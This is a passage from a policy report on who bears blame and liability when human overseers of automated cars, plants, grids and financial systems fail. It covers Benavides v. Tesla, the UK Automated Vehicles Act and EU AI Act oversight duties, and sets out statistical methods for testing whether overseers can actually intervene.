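Adding a human had a larger effect on how people judged the machine. In the second study, participants gave a fully automated car or its maker 75.6 points of blame, but about 16 points less (59.5) when a human who was supposed to supervise the car also failed to act.

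*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people blame a driver less if she was less able to prevent the crash. The researchers recruited 250 licensed drivers, of whom 238 passed the attention checks. Each read one of five stories in which a partly automated car suddenly signalled its driver to take over, she failed to do so and the car crashed. Depending on the story, she had been watching the road, using the entertainment system or daydreaming.

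Participants rated a distracted driver's awareness about 31 points lower than an attentive driver's, and thought less aware drivers were less able to take control. But these ratings had no significant effect on how responsible they held the driver. They blamed a daydreaming driver about as much as one who had chosen to read the news. They rated the manufacturer's responsibility about 56 points below the driver's. Many explained that the driver had agreed to supervise the car and should have expected it to fail.

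The participants had a median age of 25, and most had rarely or never driven a partly automated car. Beckers and colleagues did not tell them how badly people supervise automation, so their study does not show whether expert testimony on this would change a jury's mind.

Removing the driver's controls shifts some blame to the manufacturer, according to earlier studies that Beckers and colleagues cite. People may still place some blame on the vehicle's occupants. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) describes research in which people held even the occupants of fully automated vehicles responsible, partly because they expected the occupants to foresee possible harm.

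### Britain's immunity for the person in the driving seat

The UK Parliament departed from this intuition in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Someone who sits where she could control an authorised self-driving car, but isn't controlling it, is its "user-in-charge". Under section 47, she is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself. If the car has already put itself in a dangerous position when she takes over, she is also not criminally liable for what results, provided she then drives as a careful and competent driver would.

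Section 48 removes the immunity in four situations:

- The period for responding to a handover request has ended. She is still protected if the offence results from the car failing to deal safely with her lack of response.
- She leaves the car somewhere it is illegal to park.
- The car uses a toll road and nobody pays.
- She has tampered with the car so that it drives itself where it isn't authorised to, or knows that someone else has.

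Section 49 treats her as the driver for other purposes, so she must still be qualified and fit to drive. The Act also makes it an offence to use a self-driving car if its dangerous state would have been obvious to a careful user when she switched the feature on. If someone dies as a result, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

The burden of proof could weaken this immunity. A person who claims it must normally prove that the car was driving itself and that the handover period had not ended. The best evidence of both is in the car's records, which the company is likely to hold. The government can require companies to share data, and the Act gives public authorities and businesses, such as manufacturers and insurers, as examples of recipients. The detailed rules should also give the data to people who need it for their defence.

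The Act moves responsibility for driving to companies. Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which must be in good financial standing and has general responsibility for keeping the vehicle safe and legal. For vehicles without a user-in-charge, ministers can create licences for operators, who would have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems on a journey. Under such a scheme, the licensed company would have had that responsibility in the Austin school bus incident, regardless of what its helper answered.

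However, section 47 protects only someone inside the vehicle, and a remote driver who steers it has no equivalent immunity. A remote helper who gives advice is less exposed to liability for driving offences because she isn't controlling the vehicle.

Most of this is not yet available. The government can't authorise a vehicle until a statement of safety principles has taken effect, and it was still consulting on the detailed rules in early 2026. It aimed to introduce the full scheme in the second half of 2027 and to issue permits for pilot taxi and bus services earlier.

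Compensation is handled separately, under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. When an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victims and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Victims therefore don't have to prove a software defect before being paid.

### Benavides v. Tesla

American courts usually divide fault after a crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home through Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

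McGee's own conduct was bad. He was pressing the accelerator on a road with a 45 mph speed limit. But according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads that its own instructions excluded, including this one. The car had also locked him out of Autopilot for inattention 23 times in three months, once on that same drive. Each time, he could clear the lockout by shifting into park and back into drive.

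In August 2025 a federal jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer.

In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed. In July, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). That limit would cut the punitive damages to about $128 million. The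 U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), last updated on 9 July, lists the appeal as pending.

Business and insurance groups defend Tesla in a joint filing, the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). The plaintiffs had argued that the car should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, monitored the driver with a camera and braked for hazards outside its lane. The groups reply that these features were not standard in 2019, that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash, and that braking for objects beside the road could cause rear-end collisions. They also warn that companies will stop adding safety features if each one obliges them to add more.

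The warning about braking is reasonable. The argument is weaker on lockouts, because Tesla already had one and needed only to make it last longer. An expert for the plaintiffs testified that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. That is plausible but hard to prove, since McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot.

The split affects the victims as well as Tesla. If $42.6 million is 33 percent of the compensation, the total was about $129 million and McGee's share was about $86 million, which few drivers could pay. Florida defendants generally pay only their own share, so victims can be left to bear the loss that a jury assigns to an individual. In this case, the punitive damages would more than cover McGee's share if they survive the appeal.

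An injured driver found 67 percent at fault would recover nothing by suing Tesla in most states, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025).

### Naming a manager in advance

British financial regulators assign some responsibility before anything goes wrong. After the 2008 crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016, requires firms to give regulators a written statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, a regulator can penalise her if it shows she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Firms must also certify each year that certain other staff, including people who approve or monitor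 trading algorithms, are fit for their jobs.

In 2018, a failed computer migration at the bank TSB left many customers unable to access their accounts, and in 2022 regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had relied on a supplier's assurances that it was ready without checking them adequately. Penalising him made more sense than penalising the staff who had to work with the new system, because he had the rank and authority to ask for better evidence or a delay.

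The evidence that the regime changes behaviour is weak. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2020 evaluation, about 95 percent of the firms surveyed reported a positive effect on individual behaviour, but answering their own regulator may have biased their responses. Regulators have fined few senior managers, which could mean that the regime prevents misconduct or that regulators rarely enforce it. In 2025, the government and regulators proposed reducing the regime's administrative costs.

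The Automated Vehicles Act borrows part of this approach. A company can be required to name a person, with that person's consent, as responsible for the safety information it gives the government. If the information is false or incomplete, that person can be guilty along with the company unless they prove they took all reasonable precautions. The maximum sentence is five years. Uber had not named anyone in this way before the Tempe crash, and prosecutors charged only the driver.

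### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design a high-risk AI system so that its overseers can understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, avoid trusting it too much, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The organisation must also tell employees before it uses such a system at work.

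These duties are not yet in force. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reports that a 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The duties apply unevenly across the four sectors.

| Sector | Do Articles 14 and 26 apply? |
|---|---|
| Road vehicles | Not directly to AI in the vehicle, which comes under vehicle approval rules; yes to AI safety components in road traffic management |
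| Factories and process plants | AI in machines comes mainly under the Machinery Regulation; chemical production is not on the Annex III list |
| Power grids | Yes, for AI safety components in electricity supply |
| Trading and payments | Trading is not on the list, and fraud detection is exempt; credit scoring of individuals is covered |

Article 14 therefore does not help the bank analyst who reviews flagged payments, but it may help a grid dispatcher. Annex III also lists AI that monitors and evaluates workers, so a company that used AI to score its overseers' attention or speed might have to arrange human oversight of that system too.

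Under draft guidelines from the European Commission, adding a person doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't overturn its output. This is a useful rule against token oversight, but regulators will find compliance hard to check. Bauer notes that they can see that a company assigned and trained someone, but can't easily see whether that person could catch a mistake. He cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians read knee scans with AI help, and over-reliance on the AI accounted for 45.5 percent of their errors.

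Neither article specifies who pays for an accident or gives the overseer immunity. The Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in February 2025. The main new EU law on compensation is the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026 and which covers products sold after that date. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove.

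Under the directive, a manufacturer owes a victim full compensation even if another person's error, such as an overseer's, contributed to the injury along with the defect, though national law may let the manufacturer recover part of the money from that person. Under that rule, McGee's 67 percent share of the blame would not have reduced what Tesla owed Benavides's family. If the overseer is the one injured, her own fault can reduce her claim. An injured robot technician could still sue the maker of a defective cell controller, but a bank couldn't use the directive to recover trading losses, because the directive covers injury and damage to private property, not purely financial loss.

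### What liability can change

Liability gives an overseer a reason to be careful only if being careful can change the outcome. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs once in 10,000 shifts, and missing it would cost her $500,000 in lost earnings and legal bills.

| | Useful warning | Warning far too late |
|---|---|---|
| Faults she stops if careful | 90% | 2% |
| Faults she stops if careless | 50% | 1% |
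| What being careful saves her per shift | $20 | $0.50 |

In the first case, the threat is probably enough to make her put her phone away. In the second, the penalty would have to be $20 million to give her the same incentive, and she could never pay it. Raising a penalty has no effect once it exceeds what a person owns. A better warning would increase her incentive without any change in the law.

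A company's incentive to prevent accidents depends on how much of the loss it bears. Suppose accidents cost $1 million a year on average, and a $400,000 safeguard would halve that. A company that pays for every accident saves $500,000 and buys the safeguard. If it pays only 33 percent, as Tesla did before punitive damages, it saves $165,000 and doesn't buy it. The safeguard pays for itself only if the company bears at least 80 percent of the loss.

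A company in that position has a reason to keep a person in the loop even if she can't prevent accidents. She takes a share of the fault, and Awad and colleagues' results suggest that her presence makes the public blame the machine less. Managers may keep her there without intending to shift blame, because removing her looks expensive and a proper safeguard never seems worth its cost.

The effect is weaker when the overseer is an employee, because employers generally have to compensate people their staff injure through negligence at work. The employee can still take the criminal blame, lose her job and become unemployable. Punitive damages can restore the company's incentive, but only in the rare cases that reach a jury and survive an appeal. It would be more reliable to make the company pay victims in full from the start, and to reserve personal penalties for conduct the overseer could have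 avoided, such as deliberately ignoring an alarm.

### A pledge as proof of a real fallback

A company could also promise to pay heavily if its human fallback fails, to show that the fallback works. Bauer models this kind of promise. A client can't see whether a provider's staff could take over when its AI fails, but a provider with capable staff will pay out less often, so it can afford a promise that a weaker provider can't.

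To compensate the client on average, the pledge must be at least

*v* / (*θ*(1 − *s*))

where *v* is the value of the job, *θ* is the chance of proving a failure, and *s* is the reduction in that chance because the checking tool and the AI make the same mistakes. If a job is worth $100,000, *θ* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.25, the pledge must be about $167,000. The provider also needs enough money or insurance to pay it, and a court has to be willing to enforce it. A court that allows only compensation for the actual loss would stop at $100,000, and the pledge would no longer prove anything.

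English courts can enforce a payment larger than the loss if it protects a legitimate interest. In Bauer's model, courts recognise human fallback as such an interest only if clients already pay for it, and clients pay for it only if courts will enforce the pledge. Because of this mutual dependence, Bauer argues, the arrangement could collapse if insurers withdrew for long enough, and could fail to recover when they returned.

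The core mathematics has been checked by computer, but the model also relies on assumptions about courts, and Bauer knows of no court that has recognised such an interest. He calibrated the model's values instead of estimating them from market data. He declares that he runs a compliance consultancy and publishes a practitioner book based on this research. The model concerns professional services sold to clients, so it applies only loosely to a power grid or a car. A buyer can still use its basic idea by asking a supplier that advertises human oversight what it will pay if the oversight fails. The supplier must pay from its own funds, because making its staff pay would only show that it had found someone to blame.

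### Terms an overseer can ask for

An overseer can't rewrite liability law, but she can negotiate some of its effects before she accepts the job, ideally through a union.

| Term | What to ask for | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Legal defence | A lawyer of her own choice from the first interview, including after she leaves | Prevent a prosecution |
| Indemnity | The employer pays civil claims against her and gives up any right to recover the money from her | Cover deliberate wrongdoing |
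| Insurance | A policy that names her role and has no exclusion for AI | Pay most criminal fines |
| Records | Copies of logs, video and alarm data after any incident | Help if the system never recorded what it showed her |
| Training | Practice on realistic failures, with a record of what it covered | Make an impossible response possible |
| Pay | A wage that reflects the risk, and no bonus for avoiding stops | Replace insurance against a ruinous loss |

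An overseer's choice of lawyer matters because her interests may conflict with her employer's. A company under investigation benefits if the evidence points to the overseer's inattention rather than the company's design, and she benefits from the reverse. A lawyer who represents both can't argue either case fully.

Employers do not automatically have to indemnify their employees. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), an English lorry driver had injured his father, a colleague. The employer's insurer paid the father, then sued the driver in the employer's name and won. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct, but the ruling shows why the contract should cover indemnity. California law, by contrast, requires employers to cover losses that employees suffer as a direct consequence of doing their jobs.

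Some penalties have to stay with the person penalized. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority forbids firms to pay the fines it imposes on their employees, and forbids insurance against those fines. Without these bans, a named manager could pass the penalty back to the firm. The regulator does allow insurance for defence costs. Junior overseers have good reason to ask for broader protection than senior managers, because they have less power to change the system.

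She should also ask to see the insurance policy. Bauer describes exclusions for generative AI that insurers introduced in January 2026, so an older assurance that "the company is insured" may no longer be true for her work. Policies for directors and officers often don't cover control-room staff.

Training can hurt the overseer's legal position as well as help it. After the 1984 robot death described earlier, investigators pointed to the worker's training as a reason to focus on his behaviour. A signed form saying that she "understands the system's limitations" proves little about her ability to respond but could be strong evidence against her in court, so she should sign only for what she has practised.

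Higher pay is a poor substitute for these protections. If an overseer has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of losing $500,000, her average loss is $50 a year, which her employer could easily add to her wages. But an accident would still ruin her. The employer should carry the risk mainly because it can spread the loss across many workers and years.

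## Testing the arrangement before and during use

A safety case often includes claims about people, such as that an operator will close a valve within nine minutes of an alarm. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways of checking such claims. An auditor can use a checklist to check, for example, whether the overseer has been trained and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers can have overseers monitor the system for a set time, then count how many faulty outputs they catch and how often they intervene correctly.

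An overseer can satisfy every item on a checklist and still fail to stop the machine. Trials are better evidence but cost more, so it makes sense to run the cheapest ones first and redesign a duty as soon as a trial shows that the overseer can't perform it.

### From the desk to the live system

In a desk walk-through, the design team takes each duty from the written record and talks it through, minute by minute, with someone who will do the job. The framework by Gaube and colleagues, which grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, includes five questions that suit this stage:

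- Do the overseers have the right information, early enough?
- Can they notice it among everything else on the screen?
- Will they interpret it correctly?
- Do they have the authority, skill and willingness to act?
- Is the action available and workable in that situation?

If the answer to any of these questions is no, that is a reason to change the design before paying for simulator time. Gaube and colleagues tried their documentation template on four cases, including air traffic control and hiring. In the hiring case, they found by writing down the roles that two overseers might each leave a problem for the other to handle.

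*Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) offers a table that traces each gap in responsibility to a requirement for human oversight. Experts gave the resulting requirements higher average scores than those from a standard method on six of seven quality measures. But most participants were students, and better requirements don't show that anyone can do the job. A walk-through doesn't show this either, because people only describe what they ought to do.

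In the next stage, overseers work mostly uneventful shifts in a simulator, where failures occur without warning. Some shifts should contain no failure, and others should combine problems, such as a fault that also silences its own alarm.

Live drills use the real equipment, staff and telephone lines, but with a harmless event. A trading firm can disconnect its order router after the market closes and time how long that takes. A bank can send a fake invoice that requests payment to an account it owns. A plant operator can walk to the actual valve and turn it while the line is out of service. Drills expose problems that a simulator leaves out, such as a locked door or an out-of-date phone number. Staff also need an agreed phrase that means "this is a real emergency", in case one starts during the drill.

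The last step is a staged release, in which the company starts small and expands only after meeting targets it set beforehand. California regulates driverless taxis partly in this way. In March 2025, the state's motor vehicle department approved a larger territory for Waymo, including San Jose. Waymo then asked the Public Utilities Commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan. Waymo submitted another updated plan in January 2026 for an expansion that included San Diego, Sacramento and a new vehicle.

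Those stages concern places and vehicles, but the overseers' workload needs stages too. If a company tried out 300 cars with all 70 of its remote helpers on duty, each helper would have about four cars. In the full service, with 3,000 cars, each would have about 43. The company has to reduce the number of helpers in the pilot proportionally, or it will learn little from the pilot about the full service.

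### Who takes part and what to measure

The engineers who built a system are the easiest people to recruit for tests, but their results are the least informative. A carmaker should test ordinary owners, including older people, new drivers and people with disabilities. An employer should test recent recruits and people at the end of a night shift, because failures will also happen when these people are on duty.

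The results for each group need to stay separate. Suppose 30 rested day staff all succeed and 5 of 30 night staff fail. The night staff's failure rate is 17 percent, but the combined rate is only 8 percent, which would fall within a limit of 10 percent.

| Measure | What to record | Why it isn't enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whether she noticed, when, and from what signal | She may notice the fault and misread it |
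| Response time | Time to her first deliberate action and to the end of the task, for every participant | She may act quickly and wrongly |
| Correct action | Whether she did the right thing, and whether she left a healthy system alone | She may do the right thing too late |
| Outcome | How close the process came to harm | She may have been lucky |

The safety case should also state how much the overseer has to do. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding levels of effective oversight. At the lowest, she takes over when the machine fails or reaches its limits. At the next, she has to detect its errors. At the highest, she and the machine together do better than either alone, so a trial at that level also has to count the harm from her unnecessary interventions.

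### How many trials are enough

If a person's true probability of failure is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound on *p* after *n* trials without a failure:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an operator responds correctly in all 30 trials, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the probability of failure is 9.5 percent. This only just supports the 10 percent failure probability usually assumed for an operator's response. A single failure in the 30 trials raises the bound to about 15 percent.

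| Failures observed | Upper bound after 30 trials | Trials needed to show less than 10% | Trials needed to show less than 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 29 | 299 |
| 1 | 14.9% | 46 | 473 |
| 2 | 19.5% | 61 | 628 |

The employer has to fix the number of trials in advance. If it keeps adding trials until the result looks good, it will eventually pass some operators who should have failed.

A small test can also reject a good arrangement. An operator with a true failure rate of 5 percent is well within the 10 percent target, but has only a 23 percent chance of completing 29 trials without a failure. An employer that expects occasional failures should plan for a larger test from the start.

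The formula assumes independent trials. Testing ten people three times each doesn't provide 30 independent trials, because someone who misunderstands a display will probably misunderstand it every time. If the correlation between one person's results is 0.5, the 30 trials provide roughly as much information as 15 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate after no failures rises to about 18 percent. Thirty trials of one scenario are also weak evidence of how people will perform in a different one.

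### Why people should not expect the failure

In the earlier signal-detection example, the bank analyst caught 21 percent of frauds when one payment in 1,000 was fraudulent. If she knows that half the payments in a test are fraudulent, then by the same calculation she would catch 93 percent, with no more ability than before. A bank that relied on this test would estimate her failure rate at 7 percent, when it is 79 percent on real payments.

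Operators also respond faster when they expect a failure. The operator in the earlier pressure example needed five minutes to find the cause, which left her one minute to spare. If colleagues tell her beforehand that an exercise involves the feed valve, she might find the cause in one minute, and she would appear to have five minutes to spare.

The driving experiments with repeated takeovers showed that only the first failure really surprises a participant. Researchers should therefore report first responses separately. Each participant can provide only one surprise trial, so 30 trials need 30 people.

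A control room can't recruit 30 new operators, but it can test its existing ones repeatedly over time. If each of 12 operators faces one unannounced event every quarter, the control room gets 48 trials a year. If the trials were independent, that would be enough to show a failure rate below 10 percent, even with one failure. They count for somewhat less because the same people take part each time. Staff can know that the trials happen without knowing when.

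People in a simulator expect something to go wrong sooner or later, so any simulator trial probably overstates somewhat how well overseers would perform in real use.

### What to watch in service

Once the system is running, managers have plenty of data, but most of it has more than one explanation.

| Measure | Reassuring reading | How it can mislead | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
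| Override rate | Few overrides mean the machine is usually right | Staff may be approving without looking | Planted faults |
| Alarm rate | Fewer alarms mean a calmer plant | Someone may have suppressed alarms, or the alarm software may have failed | Test signals, and faults that staff found by other means |
| Time to answer | A short average means there are enough staff | A few very long waits barely change it, and haste also shortens it | The slowest 1 percent, and the share of correct answers |
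| Near misses | Fewer reports mean less danger | Staff may have stopped reporting | Automatic records of hard braking or exceeded limits |
| Staffing at peak demand | The rota covers the busiest hour | People may be on a break, and last year's peak may not have included an emergency like the San Francisco power cut | Staff actually logged in, and a simulated surge |
| Overtime | A low average means rested staff | One person may be covering everyone's absences | The longest run of hours for each person |

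If helpers answer 99 requests in five seconds each and one in ten minutes, the average is about 11 seconds. A manager would probably be pleased with that average, even though an ambulance may have been waiting during the ten-minute delay.

An override rate that matches the system's fault rate doesn't show that the overseer is overriding the right decisions. If 1 percent of a system's decisions are faulty and an overseer overrides 1 percent, she may be stopping every faulty decision or none of them. If a manager sets a target for the override rate, the overseer will meet it whether or not the decisions she overrides are faulty.

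### Investigating without blame

An overseer who nearly misses an alarm may be the only person who knows, and she has little reason to report it if she could lose her job for doing so. American aviation has dealt with this problem since the 1970s by letting pilots report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

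An employer can copy the main features. Reports should go to someone outside the overseer's line of management, who removes names before passing the reports on. The employer should extend its promise about good-faith stops to honest mistakes that staff report, and define the exceptions, such as deliberately disabling an alarm. It should also tell staff what it changed because of their reports, since people stop reporting when they see no changes.

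After an accident, an outside investigator may be more credible. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to appoint civil servants as inspectors of automated vehicle incidents. Under the Act, their job is to find causes and reduce risk, not to establish blame or liability. They can also investigate near misses, where an incident could have caused damage but didn't.

The inspectors can demand information and search premises with a warrant, or without one if waiting would undermine the investigation. If the police are investigating the same incident, an inspector can require them to let her interview a witness first, even one they suspect of an offence. Obstructing an inspector carries up to two years in prison, and so does disclosing without authority what an inspector has learned.

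The Department for Transport plans to model the inspectors on Britain's existing air, marine and rail accident branches. The inspectors' recommendations will not be binding, and a "data-sharing firewall" will keep their evidence from the regulator that imposes sanctions. APIL, an association of injury lawyers, supports the plan, although its members earn their living by establishing liability.

An overseer still has reason to be careful about what she tells an inspector. A report can't express an opinion on blame, but it can include findings that let a reader infer it. The Act leaves to later regulations whether courts may use the reports or the evidence behind them. The firewall doesn't stop the police from collecting their own evidence. Ministers should settle admissibility before the first serious crash, because after one there will be pressure to give prosecutors whatever exists.

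The scheme covers incidents involving authorised vehicles, so a prototype with a safety driver, like Uber's at Tempe, would normally fall outside it. It also has no vehicles to cover yet, since in June 2026 the UK government was still seeking views on its draft safety principles, according to its *Automated vehicles* (2026).

### When to take a duty away

Trials and incident reports are of little use unless bad results change who does what. The company should write down in advance which results will make it withdraw a duty from a person, because after a bad result it can always find a reason to wait. Withdrawing a duty means no longer relying on anyone in that role to perform it. This is a judgement on the arrangement and need not penalise the person who failed.

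Under the Act, a minister can suspend a vehicle's authorisation while officials investigate a suspected problem, and can withdraw it after establishing that the vehicle broke a requirement, committed a traffic infraction or no longer drives safely and legally everywhere it is supposed to. An employer could apply the same two steps to the duties it gives human overseers.

| Trigger | Immediate step | When to withdraw the duty |
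|---|---|---|
| Too many failures in unannounced trials | Add a second person or an automatic backup | Further trials confirm that the failure rate exceeds the safety case's assumption |
| The information or control she needs is out of service | Suspend the duty until someone repairs it | The fault keeps returning |
| Staffing or rest falls below the minimum | Reduce the number of vehicles, payments or machines in operation | The company can't staff the job reliably |
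| New software, equipment or duties | Suspend until she has passed new trials | She can't do the revised job in the time available |
| A trained, attentive person did what the procedure required and harm still followed | Suspend and investigate | No practical change would have let her prevent it |

Chance alone will produce some bad quarters. If operators really fail 10 percent of the time, about 11 percent of quarters will have three or more failures in 12 trials, and under 3 percent will have four or more. A plant might therefore suspend the duty after three failures and withdraw it after four, unless there is a clear explanation. If a missed response could kill many people, one failure may be enough for a suspension.

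The plan also has to state what will replace the overseer. A driverless fleet can park, but a power grid must be kept in balance some other way. If nothing else can do the job, the company was relying on someone who couldn't do it either, and it should reduce or stop the operation.

### What an outside audit can show

A company checking its own overseers has an interest in the result, so an independent audit should help. How much it helps depends on what the auditors examined. According to Waymo (2025), the certification company TÜV SÜD's 2025 audit of its remote assistance compared training and working practices with guidance from AVSC, an industry consortium, partly during a site visit. TÜV SÜD also audited how Waymo manages its safety case, reading policy documents and interviewing staff to check that Waymo applied its policies consistently.

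This is reasonable evidence that Waymo had procedures and followed them. Waymo's announcement gives no figures for how often helpers answered correctly, how long vehicles waited or how many requests the staff could handle at once, and it describes no test with planted questions or a simulated surge in requests. Following AVSC's guidance also can't show that the guidance is demanding enough.

A short visit would also probably have missed rare mistakes. If helpers gave a dangerous answer to one request in 10,000 and the auditors watched 2,000 answers, the auditors would have had an 82 percent chance of seeing no dangerous ones.

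Auditors can do more than this, and TÜV SÜD had already done so. Waymo (2024) announced that TÜV SÜD had reviewed its programme for working with emergency services. According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024), that review included closed-course tests of whether the vehicle could recognise officers' instructions and cope with an active accident scene. A similar audit of remote assistance would test the helpers, for example by sending them questions whose answers the auditors already knew.

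Audits of safety drivers have a similar weakness. *Argo AI Conforms to Autonomous Vehicle Testing Standards According to Leading Independent* (PR Newswire, 2021), a company press release, describes TÜV SÜD's review of how the self-driving firm Argo AI selected, trained and supervised its test drivers, including a four-week course. Those were sensible things to check after the Tempe crash, but the measure that mattered most there was how long the driver looked away from the road, which only data from the cars could show.

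### Procedure and ability

Critics make the same complaint about oversight rules in general. Langer and colleagues warn that a checklist can lead a regulator to assume oversight works without verifying that it does. Without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could defend whatever it had done as the best possible option.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act already sets out what overseers must be able to do. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) turns this into a check of whether human operators "are able to supervise" the system and intervene when necessary, alongside checks of whether the organisation has documented its governance. Ability is the right thing to check, but somebody still has to design a trial with a pass mark. Standards bodies were still working on this in 2025.

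The practical defence of checklists is stronger. Langer and colleagues acknowledge that small firms would struggle to pay for trials, which need people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction. The results from one workplace may not apply to another, and nobody has settled how often to repeat trials or whether every software update or change of staff requires a new one. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for instance by running a trial when a checklist gives an unclear result.

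Running a trial only when a checklist gives an unclear result would miss the worst cases, because a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. Waymo or Argo could have met every item on the checklist and still had overseers who responded too slowly. Whether to run a trial should depend on how much harm a failed response could do.

British officials have left much of this open. In its 2025 call for evidence, the Department for Transport asked how often people who use self-driving cars should be trained or tested. It also asked what skills remote assistants need, what limits to set on their hours, and what should determine how many vehicles each may support.

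Regulators could leave unannounced trials to companies and require any company that relies on a person as a safeguard to log who took part in each trial, at what point in their shift, what went wrong and how many failed. An inspector could read the log in an afternoon and then ask the company to repeat one of the trials while she watched.
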